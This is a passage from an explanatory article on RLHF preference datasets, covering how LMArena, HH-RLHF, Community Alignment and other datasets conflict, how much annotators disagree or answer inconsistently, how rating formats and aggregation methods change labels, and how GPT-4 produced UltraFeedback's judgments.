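The features capture much of what a reward model can learn from the labels, achieving on average 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, where the features miss most of the learnable pattern. The team also compared the features with the reasons that Community Alignment's annotators wrote for their choices. About 60% of the reasons matched at least one feature active in that response pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The team acknowledges that the features may not cause anyone's choice, but a reward model can learn a correlation as easily as a cause.

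### Jokes, headings and refusals

To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues picked 12 traits general enough to appear in several of them. They then took 10,000 random pairs of answers from each of five datasets and used GPT-5-mini to judge which answer in each pair had more of each trait.

Open preference datasets do contradict one another, with Reddit and LMArena generally on one side and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment on the other. Giving a flippant joke instead of real advice raises an answer's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowers it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helps a lot on LMArena but hurts more than any other trait in the comparison in PRISM. Reddit users favor answers that take a critical stance and stress harms, but Community Alignment's annotators disfavor them.

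Some preferences hold in almost every dataset. Direct, on-topic answers win across the datasets, with a gain of 36 points in Community Alignment and 31 points for concise, direct advice on Reddit. Structured formatting usually wins too. Headings, lists and bold text add 19 points on LMArena, and writing in prose instead of lists subtracts 48 points in Community Alignment.

A shared preference can still mislead a reward model. HH-RLHF's annotators give a 14-point penalty to answers that express uncertainty or deflect. They may simply want help where it is possible, but a reward model could learn to penalize all expressions of uncertainty, including honest ones.

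The sharpest conflict concerns refusals:

| Dataset | Trait of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Contains no sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfills a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
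| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfills requests that violate content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 | 15% |

These rows come from separate autoencoders, so they don't measure the same trait across datasets. Movva and colleagues checked the LMArena pairs in which the feature was strongest and found mostly proper refusals of toxic requests, which lost to answers that complied. The conflict with HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF is therefore real. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, and LMArena's refusals could also include needless refusals of harmless requests, which almost anyone would vote against.

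The effects are also only tendencies, and each dataset contains many labels that go against its own average. When two responses are otherwise evenly matched, a 31-point drop on LMArena still leaves a refusal winning about 35% of the time. In HH-RLHF, an answer that engages with a violent or illegal request still wins about 43% of the time.

### Flipping a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues then tested whether the LMArena votes against refusals affect a trained reward model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on LMArena data and evaluated it on the safety subset of RewardBench 2. The model had learned to favor unsafe answers, and it chose the right answer only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

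Next, the team took the pairs in which one answer most clearly refused and the other didn't, and swapped "chosen" and "rejected". After 1,000 swaps, accuracy on the safety subset was 46.2%. Accuracy on the other subsets, such as mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error. The two LMArena releases it used contain roughly 240,000 votes before filtering, so a small share of the labels had caused much of the problem.

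The researchers decided that refusing was right and replaced the visitors' votes with the opposite ones. RewardBench 2 then scored the result by a similar standard, so the gain shows that the edit did what they wanted, but not that visitors had misreported their own preferences. Few people would object to the flips in the cases that the paper prints, where some of the original votes rewarded sexual content or worse. But a developer could use the same method to flip votes on a political trait, and it would be much harder to agree on a benchmark for that.

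The flip also changes LMArena's leaderboard. When the team recomputed the ratings with 1,000 swapped votes, 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

### Do conflicting datasets mean conflicting people?

LMArena's visitors and HH-RLHF's annotators may want different things from a chatbot, but disagreement between the two datasets isn't enough to show this, because the datasets differ in much more than who gave the preferences.

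LMArena's visitors write their own requests. Someone who asks for an erotic story and gets a refusal has an obvious reason to vote for the other chatbot, while an annotator told to judge harmlessness has an obvious reason to pick the refusal. The same person could make both choices without changing their mind. Visitors also choose to come to LMArena and can leave at any time, whereas paid annotators work through assigned tasks. Reddit differs even more, because people wrote the answers there and voted on them as part of a public conversation.

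The choice of answers to compare can even produce a preference that few annotators hold. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasize environmental sustainability lose 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that people had asked for outfit ideas for a formal event or for help building a first website, and one of the answers lectured them about sustainability. The instruction to make the answers represent diverse values had apparently produced these lectures. The annotators rejected an irrelevant answer. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of them describe themselves as politically center or left-leaning. But a reward model trained on these choices may learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

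PRISM and Community Alignment come closest to a fair comparison between groups of people, since both sought diverse participants and asked for conversations about values. But PRISM's answers came from 21 models, while Community Alignment's came from one. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), the model whose answer a participant preferred in PRISM's first turn also wrote all the candidate answers in later turns, so the first choice limited what later choices could express. PRISM's 50-word limit on answers also left little room for headings and lists. Any of these factors could explain a difference between the two datasets.

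Comparing annotators within a single dataset gives better evidence about people. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each feature's effect varies between annotators, assuming the effects are normally distributed. Annotators differed most, by a wide margin, on prose versus lists, where the effect of prose had a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. The team estimated that 18% of annotators prefer prose, although it has the most negative effect of any feature in the dataset as a whole. For sustainability, the mean was −0.28 and the standard deviation 0.22, which implies that about 10% of annotators favor it.

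Some of these tastes vary with demographics. Annotators' politics predicted their reactions to sustainability and, more clearly, their reactions to cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details. Reactions to traditional, cautious choices that respect authority varied by country, and formatting preferences differed by age, gender and education. People evidently disagree, but even here they saw different prompts, which may explain some of the differences. For example, someone who often asks for drafts of letters has good reason to like prose.

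Accounting for annotators' personal tastes also helps predict their choices. The team fitted a general model, then adjusted only the weight on prose versus lists for each annotator. With 16 conversations per person, this improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy by 1.1 points. The gain is small, but it comes from a single feature that a developer can personalize without repeating users' political views back to them.

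A reward model could also reconcile opposite average preferences, because it takes the prompt as input. It could learn that jokes suit a casual forum post but not a request for medical advice. The autoencoders processed only the answers, so they couldn't separate a joke that fits from one that doesn't. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences in a mixture may "wash out" or influence a language model in unexpected ways. This is a prediction, since they didn't train a model on the conflicting datasets together.

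### Conflict between objectives

Some of the conflict lies between goals, and a single dataset can contain it. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, proposed a measure for this called Alignment Dimension Conflict. It requires a dataset whose pairs are sorted by objective, such as helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF. One trains a reward model on everything, makes a copy for each objective, and trains each copy further on that objective alone. If a copy gets worse at the other objectives, they conflict. For n objectives, the score is

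ADC = average over i of [ Σ (drop in accuracy on s after extra training on i)² / (n − 1) ], summed over all objectives s other than i

The score is the average of the squared losses in accuracy, with gains counted as zero. If extra training on helpfulness lowers accuracy on harmlessness by 10 points, and extra training on harmlessness lowers accuracy on helpfulness by 8 points, the score is (100 + 64) / 2 = 82.

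Wu and colleagues measured scores of 85.0 for HH-RLHF and 67.2 for UltraFeedback, using reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Their own dataset, Hummer, scored 14.4, or 11.0 with a sampling scheme that gives more weight to objectives on which the model performs poorly. Because the score squares drops in accuracy, it makes the contrast look larger than it is. If accuracy is in percentage points, a score of 85.0 corresponds to a typical drop of 9.2 points and a score of 11.0 to a drop of 3.3.

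The conflict in HH-RLHF also showed up in a test of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The initial reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 46.2% of cases. Further training on harmlessness lowered this by 22.5 points, and further training on helpfulness raised it by 6.2 points.

The metric is an imperfect measure of conflict because accuracy can fall after narrow training when a model forgets, even if the objectives are compatible. The score also depends on how the data is divided into objectives. For Hummer, GPT-4 named 37 objectives in a sample of 400 UltraFeedback pairs. To reduce conflict, it condensed them to six: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. It then scored the answers in every pair on all six, and the team assigned each pair to the objective on which the two scores differed most. Because the objectives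 were chosen for compatibility, a low score is to be expected.

The metric also doesn't measure whether HH-RLHF contradicts UltraFeedback. One could adapt it by treating each dataset as an objective, but Wu and colleagues looked only at objectives within a dataset.

### Checking labels with another reward model

Another way to compare datasets is to score them all with the same reward model. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used the reward model FsfairX to score both answers in every pair from five DPO datasets: TuluDPO (the Tulu 3 mixture), ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and Code-Preference-Pairs. In the first four, the chosen answer got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs.

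Agreement was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, in which the rejected answers are working code with bugs inserted. Other pairs give less basis for preferring one answer. FsfairX often gave similar scores to the two answers in a HelpSteer2 pair. UltraFeedback sometimes gives both answers in a pair the same rating, which makes the choice of winner arbitrary.

Djuhera and colleagues conclude that wrongly ordered pairs are common, and they call FsfairX an independent check, which is hard to accept given its training data. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built FsfairX in *RLHF Workflow* as a substitute for human feedback that open-source developers can't afford. They list about 849,000 training pairs, of which 340,000 (40%) came from UltraFeedback, so for that dataset FsfairX was grading labels of the kind it had learned from. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced about 68% of all its training labels.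 The datasets under test also overlap, since TuluDPO contains much of UltraFeedback.

This overlap should raise agreement, so it can't explain why a fifth or more of the labels failed the check. But reward models often miss that many labels even on the kind of data they trained on. When Movva and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on Community Alignment, it correctly predicted 68.7% of held-out choices. Agreement of 70–80% is therefore ordinary, and it can't show whether the label or the reward model is wrong.

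Two conflicting sets of labels can also both be free of mistakes. In the earlier example with two pools (60% rank A over B over C, 40% rank B over C over A), the fitted reward model ranked B over A over C. Using that model to check its own training data would reject every label that prefers A to B or C to A. These labels make up a third of the data, although no annotator made a mistake. The remaining labels all agree with the model's ranking, but no annotator holds that ranking.

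Djuhera and colleagues tested their choice of judge by rescoring TuluDPO and ORPO with a Skywork reward model. The score differences between chosen and rejected answers were distributed similarly under both judges, though the Skywork model produced more extreme disagreements. This only weakly supports their choice, because two models can produce similar distributions even if they disagree with the dataset's labels on different pairs.

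Filtering by reward model seems to help on tasks with checkable answers. Djuhera and colleagues selected 190,000 pairs from the five datasets based on agreement with FsfairX, prompt quality and task type, 30% fewer pairs than in TuluDPO. On 14 benchmarks in areas such as knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, models trained on this selection averaged higher than models trained on TuluDPO, by 2.1 points when they started from Llama and 2.5 when they started from Qwen. On HelpSteer3, keeping only the pairs where FsfairX agreed with the label raised the average by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Keeping only the pairs with a large gap between the two responses' scores lowered the average by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. These results don't show whether the filter discards minority tastes, which a mathematics benchmark can't measure.

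Some developers now train without the original labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, uses HH-RLHF's prompts for reinforcement learning but takes every reward from Skywork-Reward-V2. It uses the annotators' choices only to analyze the dataset. Some of those choices may still influence the finished model indirectly, since Skywork-Reward-V2 drew on Preference 700K, which includes HH-RLHF.

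## How much do annotators and labeling protocols change the labels?

Most preference pairs have only one label, so nobody can tell whether a second annotator would have agreed. Two datasets make it possible to check. For MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. For HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Both datasets first came out with only the combined labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual labels with *Diverging Preferences* and studied where annotators disagreed.

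The team counted a pair as contested if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

The usual HelpSteer2 release excludes pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, leaving about 10,000 of 12,000. Mixtures that include HelpSteer2, such as the Skywork set, therefore start with labels that show less disagreement than the original votes.

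### What people disagree about

The researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset to find out why votes split, and sorted the causes into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to about 160%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
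| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, hallucinations or broken output | 14% | 24% |

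Length is the most common cause of disagreement between annotators in both datasets. For example, one MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and sensible people could prefer either. Earlier research found that annotators as a group favor longer answers, but individuals evidently differ a lot in how much they want to read.

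Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that errors played a part in only 14% of contested pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, and they conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. The evidence is suggestive but indirect, because the researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs themselves. When three of them coded the same 50 new pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Almost any two answers also differ in length or format, so disagreement caused by an annotator picking at random could still look like a difference in taste.

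### Large margins on contested pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give similar scores to the two answers in a contested pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 do this. They trained some on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every annotator's vote, then evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs per dataset.

One of these models learned to predict the combined HelpSteer2 scores directly. Its predicted scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 when they didn't. The average gap rose to 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, and it was still 0.86 for pairs that most annotators considered tied.

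Training on every vote made the Bradley-Terry models less confident. On agreed MultiPref pairs, the average predicted chance of the chosen answer fell from 79% to 67%. But the models still weren't less confident on strongly contested pairs than on agreed ones. With majority labels, a strongly contested pair got a smaller margin than an agreed one 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% expected by chance. With all votes, the rates were 44% and 49%.

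Larger models did no better. On MultiPref, the rate was 49% for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and 40% for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model. The Skywork model also gave one answer an average 76% chance of winning in pairs that most annotators had called ties, compared with 84% in agreed pairs. One would expect this from a model whose training data contained no ties.

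Training on all votes doesn't help because a real reward model generalizes across pairs. An even split pushes a pair's margin toward zero, but a slight overall preference for longer answers can outweigh it. A margin of zero also wouldn't show whether annotators were indifferent or divided. Models that output a spread of rewards can distinguish the two somewhat better.

### Labels without a preference behind them

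*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many votes don't express a preference, although all of the above assumes they do. It draws on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people often gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Respondents without an opinion tend to answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers are called non-attitudes. Other people form a "constructed preference" on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Some labels are measurement artifacts, such as those from an annotator who misunderstood the task, and the rest are genuine preferences.

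The proposed diagnostics all ask the same person essentially the same thing more than once:

| Test | What changes | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Only the time | Non-attitude |
| Framing | The wording | Constructed preference |
| Order | Which answer comes first | Careless work |
| Cross-item | The item, but not the underlying value | No coherent position |

For the first three tests, an annotator's consistency is the share of repeated items that they label the same way both times. On a 100-point scale, two ratings up to 15 points apart can count as the same.

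Ghafouri and colleagues applied the temporal test to PRISM, where some participants happened to rate nearly the same item twice. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such cases (20%). In a robustness check with 43,933 similar pairs, the rate was 55%, so the estimate depends heavily on which items count as the same.

In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

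These numbers cover only cases selected for being inconsistent, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all labels. The classification is also partly circular. A greeting counts as a non-attitude because the researchers couldn't imagine anyone having a stable preference about it. PRISM's participants also scored several answers side by side, so a score of 10 might only mean that the other greetings on the screen were better.

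The framing test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that a single researcher judged to differ only in wording, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, 22% for questions about finding weaknesses in software, and 24% for requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Someone could reasonably dispute that the reactor requests, which mention "ignoring alarms" and "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms", are equally harmful, but one annotator rated them 100 and 0, a gap that is hard to explain that way.

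### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

The abstract reports that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so this result uses a different measure of inconsistency. Language models first sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme, the team then computed

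inconsistency = (variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme) / (expected variance of equally many of the annotator's ratings drawn at random)

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all prompts. The researchers read this as a sign of weak preferences. But one theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, and an annotator who carefully tells them apart gets a higher ratio than one who rates them all alike. So a high ratio may reflect good judgment as well as random answers.

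The team simulated panels of five annotators to measure the effect on majority labels, and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. On 17 prompts, panels drawn from the more consistent half of annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all annotators. Panels drawn from the less consistent half also differed on 11 prompts. The paper's account of the simulation doesn't derive the 18.6% from these counts.

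The 11 flips are an important comparison because some prompts sit close to the threshold, and their labels can change whenever the panel changes. The effect specific to removing inconsistent annotators is therefore probably smaller than the headline figure.

Filtering out the less consistent half of annotators makes the dataset stricter, because the more consistent half rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. This is a problem for anyone who expects noise to cancel out. It doesn't show that the stricter labels are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They also found that age, politics, education and other traits barely predict who is inconsistent, so recruiters can't solve the problem by selecting annotators on those traits.

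### Telling disagreement from noise

The two accounts predict different things when people label the same pair again. Suppose annotator i picks answer A with probability pᵢ each time, and the average of these probabilities is p. Then

- two randomly chosen annotators disagree with probability 2p(1 − p);
- one annotator, asked twice, gives different answers with an average probability equal to the average of 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ);
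- the first rate minus the second equals twice the variance of pᵢ.

If everyone picks at random, different annotators disagree 50% of the time and annotators contradict themselves 50% of the time, so the difference between the two rates is zero. If half the annotators always pick A and the other half always pick B, different annotators still disagree 50% of the time, but nobody contradicts themselves. The difference therefore measures stable disagreement, and the self-contradiction rate measures noise.

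Estimating both requires several annotators per pair and some questions repeated to the same annotator. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several annotators per pair, but widely used preference datasets rarely include repeated questions, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. They recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

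*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small repeat test in which ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Choices first marked "slightly better" were much less stable than those marked "much better", so the researchers used only the "much better" choices to test models. Many weak preferences in open datasets may be equally unstable, and merging datasets usually gives them the same weight as strong ones.

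If strong preferences are more stable in general, the pairs in which annotators strongly preferred opposite answers are the most likely to reflect real disagreement. These pairs make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, compared with the 39% and 24% that count as contested overall. Some of them may still arise because one annotator missed an error that another noticed.

Discussion can reveal such oversights. In a 2020 study of text summaries by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest (recounted in Gooding and Mansoor, 2023, *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). After they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Much of the initial disagreement was therefore fixable, although people may also defer to colleagues. Summaries are a favorable case because annotators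 can check them against the original text. Discussion is less likely to settle differences in preferred length, such as whether a question about gold or silver jewelry deserves a 356-word answer.

Repeating a question to the same annotator also won't show whether annotators interpret the instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values even though clearer instructions might remove it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions also shift the labels an annotator gives. If those conditions affect everyone in the same way, adding more annotators won't cancel the shift.

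### Differences between groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether recruiting different annotators would change the labels. Each of 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers all came from the same pool of 1,761 prompts with answers, so differences in topic are unlikely to explain the differences between groups.

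According to the abstract, men rated answers as "18% less toxic" than women did. This figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82 for choosing a higher category on the scale. If 50% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, the model would predict about 45% for men. The last column below converts each significant result the same way.

| Group and baseline | Quality rated | Odds ratio | Predicted agreement if the baseline is 50% |
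|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black, compared with White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black, compared with White participants | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
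| Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

The difference between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness is 27.1%. The abstract gives it as 27.9%, which is the figure for sensitivity. Of 70 comparisons, only the seven in the table were significant, and three or four of the 70 would reach significance by chance. Living in Germany instead of the United States made no significant difference to any rating.

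Annotators also disagreed within each group. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha within the six groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An annotator's gender, politics or ethnicity is therefore a weak predictor of how that person will rate a particular answer. Small average differences between groups can still matter when most of a dataset's annotators come from one group, because they shift the labels in a consistent direction.

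Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from different groups and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. The paper's introduction gives these differences as 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 percentage points.

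Conservative and Black participants had rated the answers as more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. One possible reason is that people who find most answers acceptable give the model less contrast to learn from. Another is that GPT-4o-mini's judgments of emotional awareness are closer to those of the White and liberal participants. It agreed with two human experts in 85% of cases on a sample of 50 answers, but that doesn't show which group's ratings its judgments resemble. The experiment shows that different groups' labels produce different models, but not that each group would prefer the model trained on its own ratings.

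All the prompts concerned gender, where group differences may be unusually large. One small model without safety training wrote all the answers, and some were grossly offensive. The team also used DPO for these comparisons, so there were no scores from a separate reward model to inspect. The size of the effects may not carry over to an ordinary mixture of prompts, such as cooking questions, code and complaint letters.

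### Ratings against rankings

The labeling format might matter as much as the people. Annotators can rate each answer on its own or choose between two, and one might expect both methods to pick the same winner. An early test came from Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*. Human annotators rated answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. For 500 pairs, the results were:

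| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both methods gave the same verdict | 40.6% |
| One method gave a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The methods picked opposite winners | 14.2% |

The reported inconsistency rate is about 60%. Most of the inconsistency comes from ties, which are common when answers of similar quality are rated on a 7-point scale. But when both methods produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time (14.2 out of 41.5), so merging the two kinds of data introduces many contradictory labels.

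It's less clear that the format caused the contradictions, because different annotators apparently did the two tasks. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well people agree when they all make direct comparisons, counting a match as 1 and a tie against a winner as one half. Agreement between one annotator and the majority of three others was 62.7%. Applying the same scoring to the table above gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and rankings, so the change of format may have added little to the existing disagreement between people.

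The comparison is cleaner for GPT-3.5 because the same model did both tasks. Its verdicts differed between the two tasks for 58% of pairs, but it picked opposite winners for only 8.9%.

The format also affected which reward model looked better. The team trained one on GPT-3.5's ratings and one on its pairwise choices, then used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared answers directly, the ratings-trained model's selections improved the win rate against a reference model by 5.3 points, and the choice-trained model's selections improved it by 11.2. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points respectively, so the clear advantage for pairwise training disappeared even though neither reward model had changed.

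*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested both direct comparison and scoring with AI evaluators, and no one seems to have replicated it with human annotators. When the researchers added a distracting feature to an answer, the evaluators changed their verdict much more often when comparing answers directly than when scoring them. When two answers were equally good, scoring often produced the correct tie, but evaluators comparing them directly still tended to pick a winner. *What Is Missing* (2026) points out that such ties give preference training no signal.

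Many projects instead ask for a graded comparison, as HelpSteer3 did. Lambert calls this the most common format, with some early work using up to eight levels.

Ali and colleagues measured what is lost by simplifying such a scale after the ratings are collected. They trained models on three versions of the same toxicity ratings. Compared with the same models before training, the full five-point scale reduced the toxicity score by 0.242, a three-point version by 0.225, and a yes-or-no version by 0.198. The five-point reduction is 22% larger than the yes-or-no one. Because no participant answered a yes-or-no question, and the yes-or-no version also dropped all neutral ratings, the result doesn't show which scale to give annotators. It does suggest that reducing detailed ratings to a binary label, as merging usually does, makes them less useful for training.

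### Majority votes and their alternatives

When several people label the same item, a builder has to decide what to do with the disagreement. Ali and colleagues compared five methods on the five-point toxicity ratings, again measuring the change from the untrained models:

| Method | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | −0.158 |
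| Use only the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. The researchers take this as evidence that disagreement contains a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority views.

The second row points to a simpler explanation, which is that an average of three ratings is less noisy than one rating and uses the whole scale. Averaging hides disagreement just as majority voting does, yet it works almost as well as keeping every rating. It also works better than using the first person's rating, even though both methods cover the same number of answers. Unanimity performed worst, but only about 15% of items had no disagreement, so that model had little data. Lower toxicity also doesn't establish fair representation, because a method could reduce toxicity while ignoring a minority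 entirely.

In experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels predicted individual annotators' choices at least as accurately as models trained on all votes. On MultiPref, accuracy was 66.3% with majority labels and 64.8% with all votes. On HelpSteer2, it was 68.3% and 67.8%. A builder who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to keep every vote, even though the two methods correspond to different voting rules.

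Both methods still assume that one answer should win. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether each answer was acceptable, without choosing a winner. For each of 107 prompts, three of them judged three answers. At least two answers had majority support for 79% of the prompts. If a prompt asks when Malaysia became independent, for example, both 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed, can be acceptable answers. Picking a single winner would label one of them as rejected.

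The 79% figure reflects how often people accepted answers, and it can't show that their choices followed coherent cultural perspectives. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Chua and colleagues rely on participants' written reasons as evidence of cultural perspectives. Either way, a rejected answer in a preference pair may be one that most people found acceptable.

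Some datasets, including HelpSteer2, avoid the problem by excluding contested pairs. Gooding and Mansoor tested how this affects a reward model. From summary pairs with several votes each, they made four training sets of 2,000 pairs: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range of agreement levels and one chosen at random. The model trained on the balanced set predicted held-out choices best, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement set did worst.

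The models also learned to reward different things. The researchers compared each model's scores with experts' ratings of other summaries, using a rank correlation on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The high-agreement model reached 0.75 for factual consistency and 0.51 for relevance, which is whether a summary picked out what mattered. The model trained on a range of agreement reached 0.35 and 0.74. Removing the contested pairs made the reward model's scores track factual consistency more closely and relevance less closely.

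## What do AI-generated judgments add to the mixture?

Collecting several human votes on every pair is expensive, and the votes often split. A language model can label a pair for far less money, and developers can write down the standard it should apply. This helps explain why AI judgments make up so much of the open mixtures. A reward model trained on these judgments learns, in part, to predict what another model would prefer, so it matters how that model made its judgments and where people would have decided differently.

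### From a rubric to a preference pair

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, and had each write an answer. They also gave each model a randomly chosen instruction, such as to admit uncertainty, to make the answers more varied.

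GPT-4 then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For each aspect, it received all four answers at once, along with a written description of what each score means, and had to give a reason for every score.

One user asked for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. GPT-4 rated four answers on instruction-following. It gave a 3 to a two-sentence answer from Falcon, a 4 to its own two-paragraph answer, which recommended a meal containing healthy fats, and a 5 to two longer answers, including a list of four guidelines from Llama 2. GPT-4 marked its own answer down because it "could provide more detail", but someone who only wanted the consensus might well have preferred that answer.

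Cui and colleagues averaged the ratings for the four aspects to get one score per answer. Suppose answer A gets 5 for instruction-following, 5 for helpfulness, 3 for truthfulness and 3 for honesty, while answer B gets 4, 3, 5 and 3. A wins by 4.0 to 3.75. If truthfulness counted twice, B would win by 4.0 to 3.8. The label here therefore depends on how the aspects are weighted as well as on GPT-4's ratings.

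Someone also has to choose which answers to pair. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes how the popular "binarized" version of UltraFeedback does this. It takes the highest-scoring answer as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected, so the rejected answer can be the runner-up or the worst of the four. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), five sets of pairs built from the same prompts had very different effects. The set that improved the finished language model most, by an average of 0.137 on four benchmarks, improved the reward model least, by 0.100 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.28 to 0.32 for the other four sets.

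GPT-4 also wrote a separate critique of each answer and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. The data-labeling company Argilla later found answers that scored 10 despite a very negative critique. It found the problem in about 2,000 examples and used the aspect ratings instead of the overall scores to train its chatbot, Notus.

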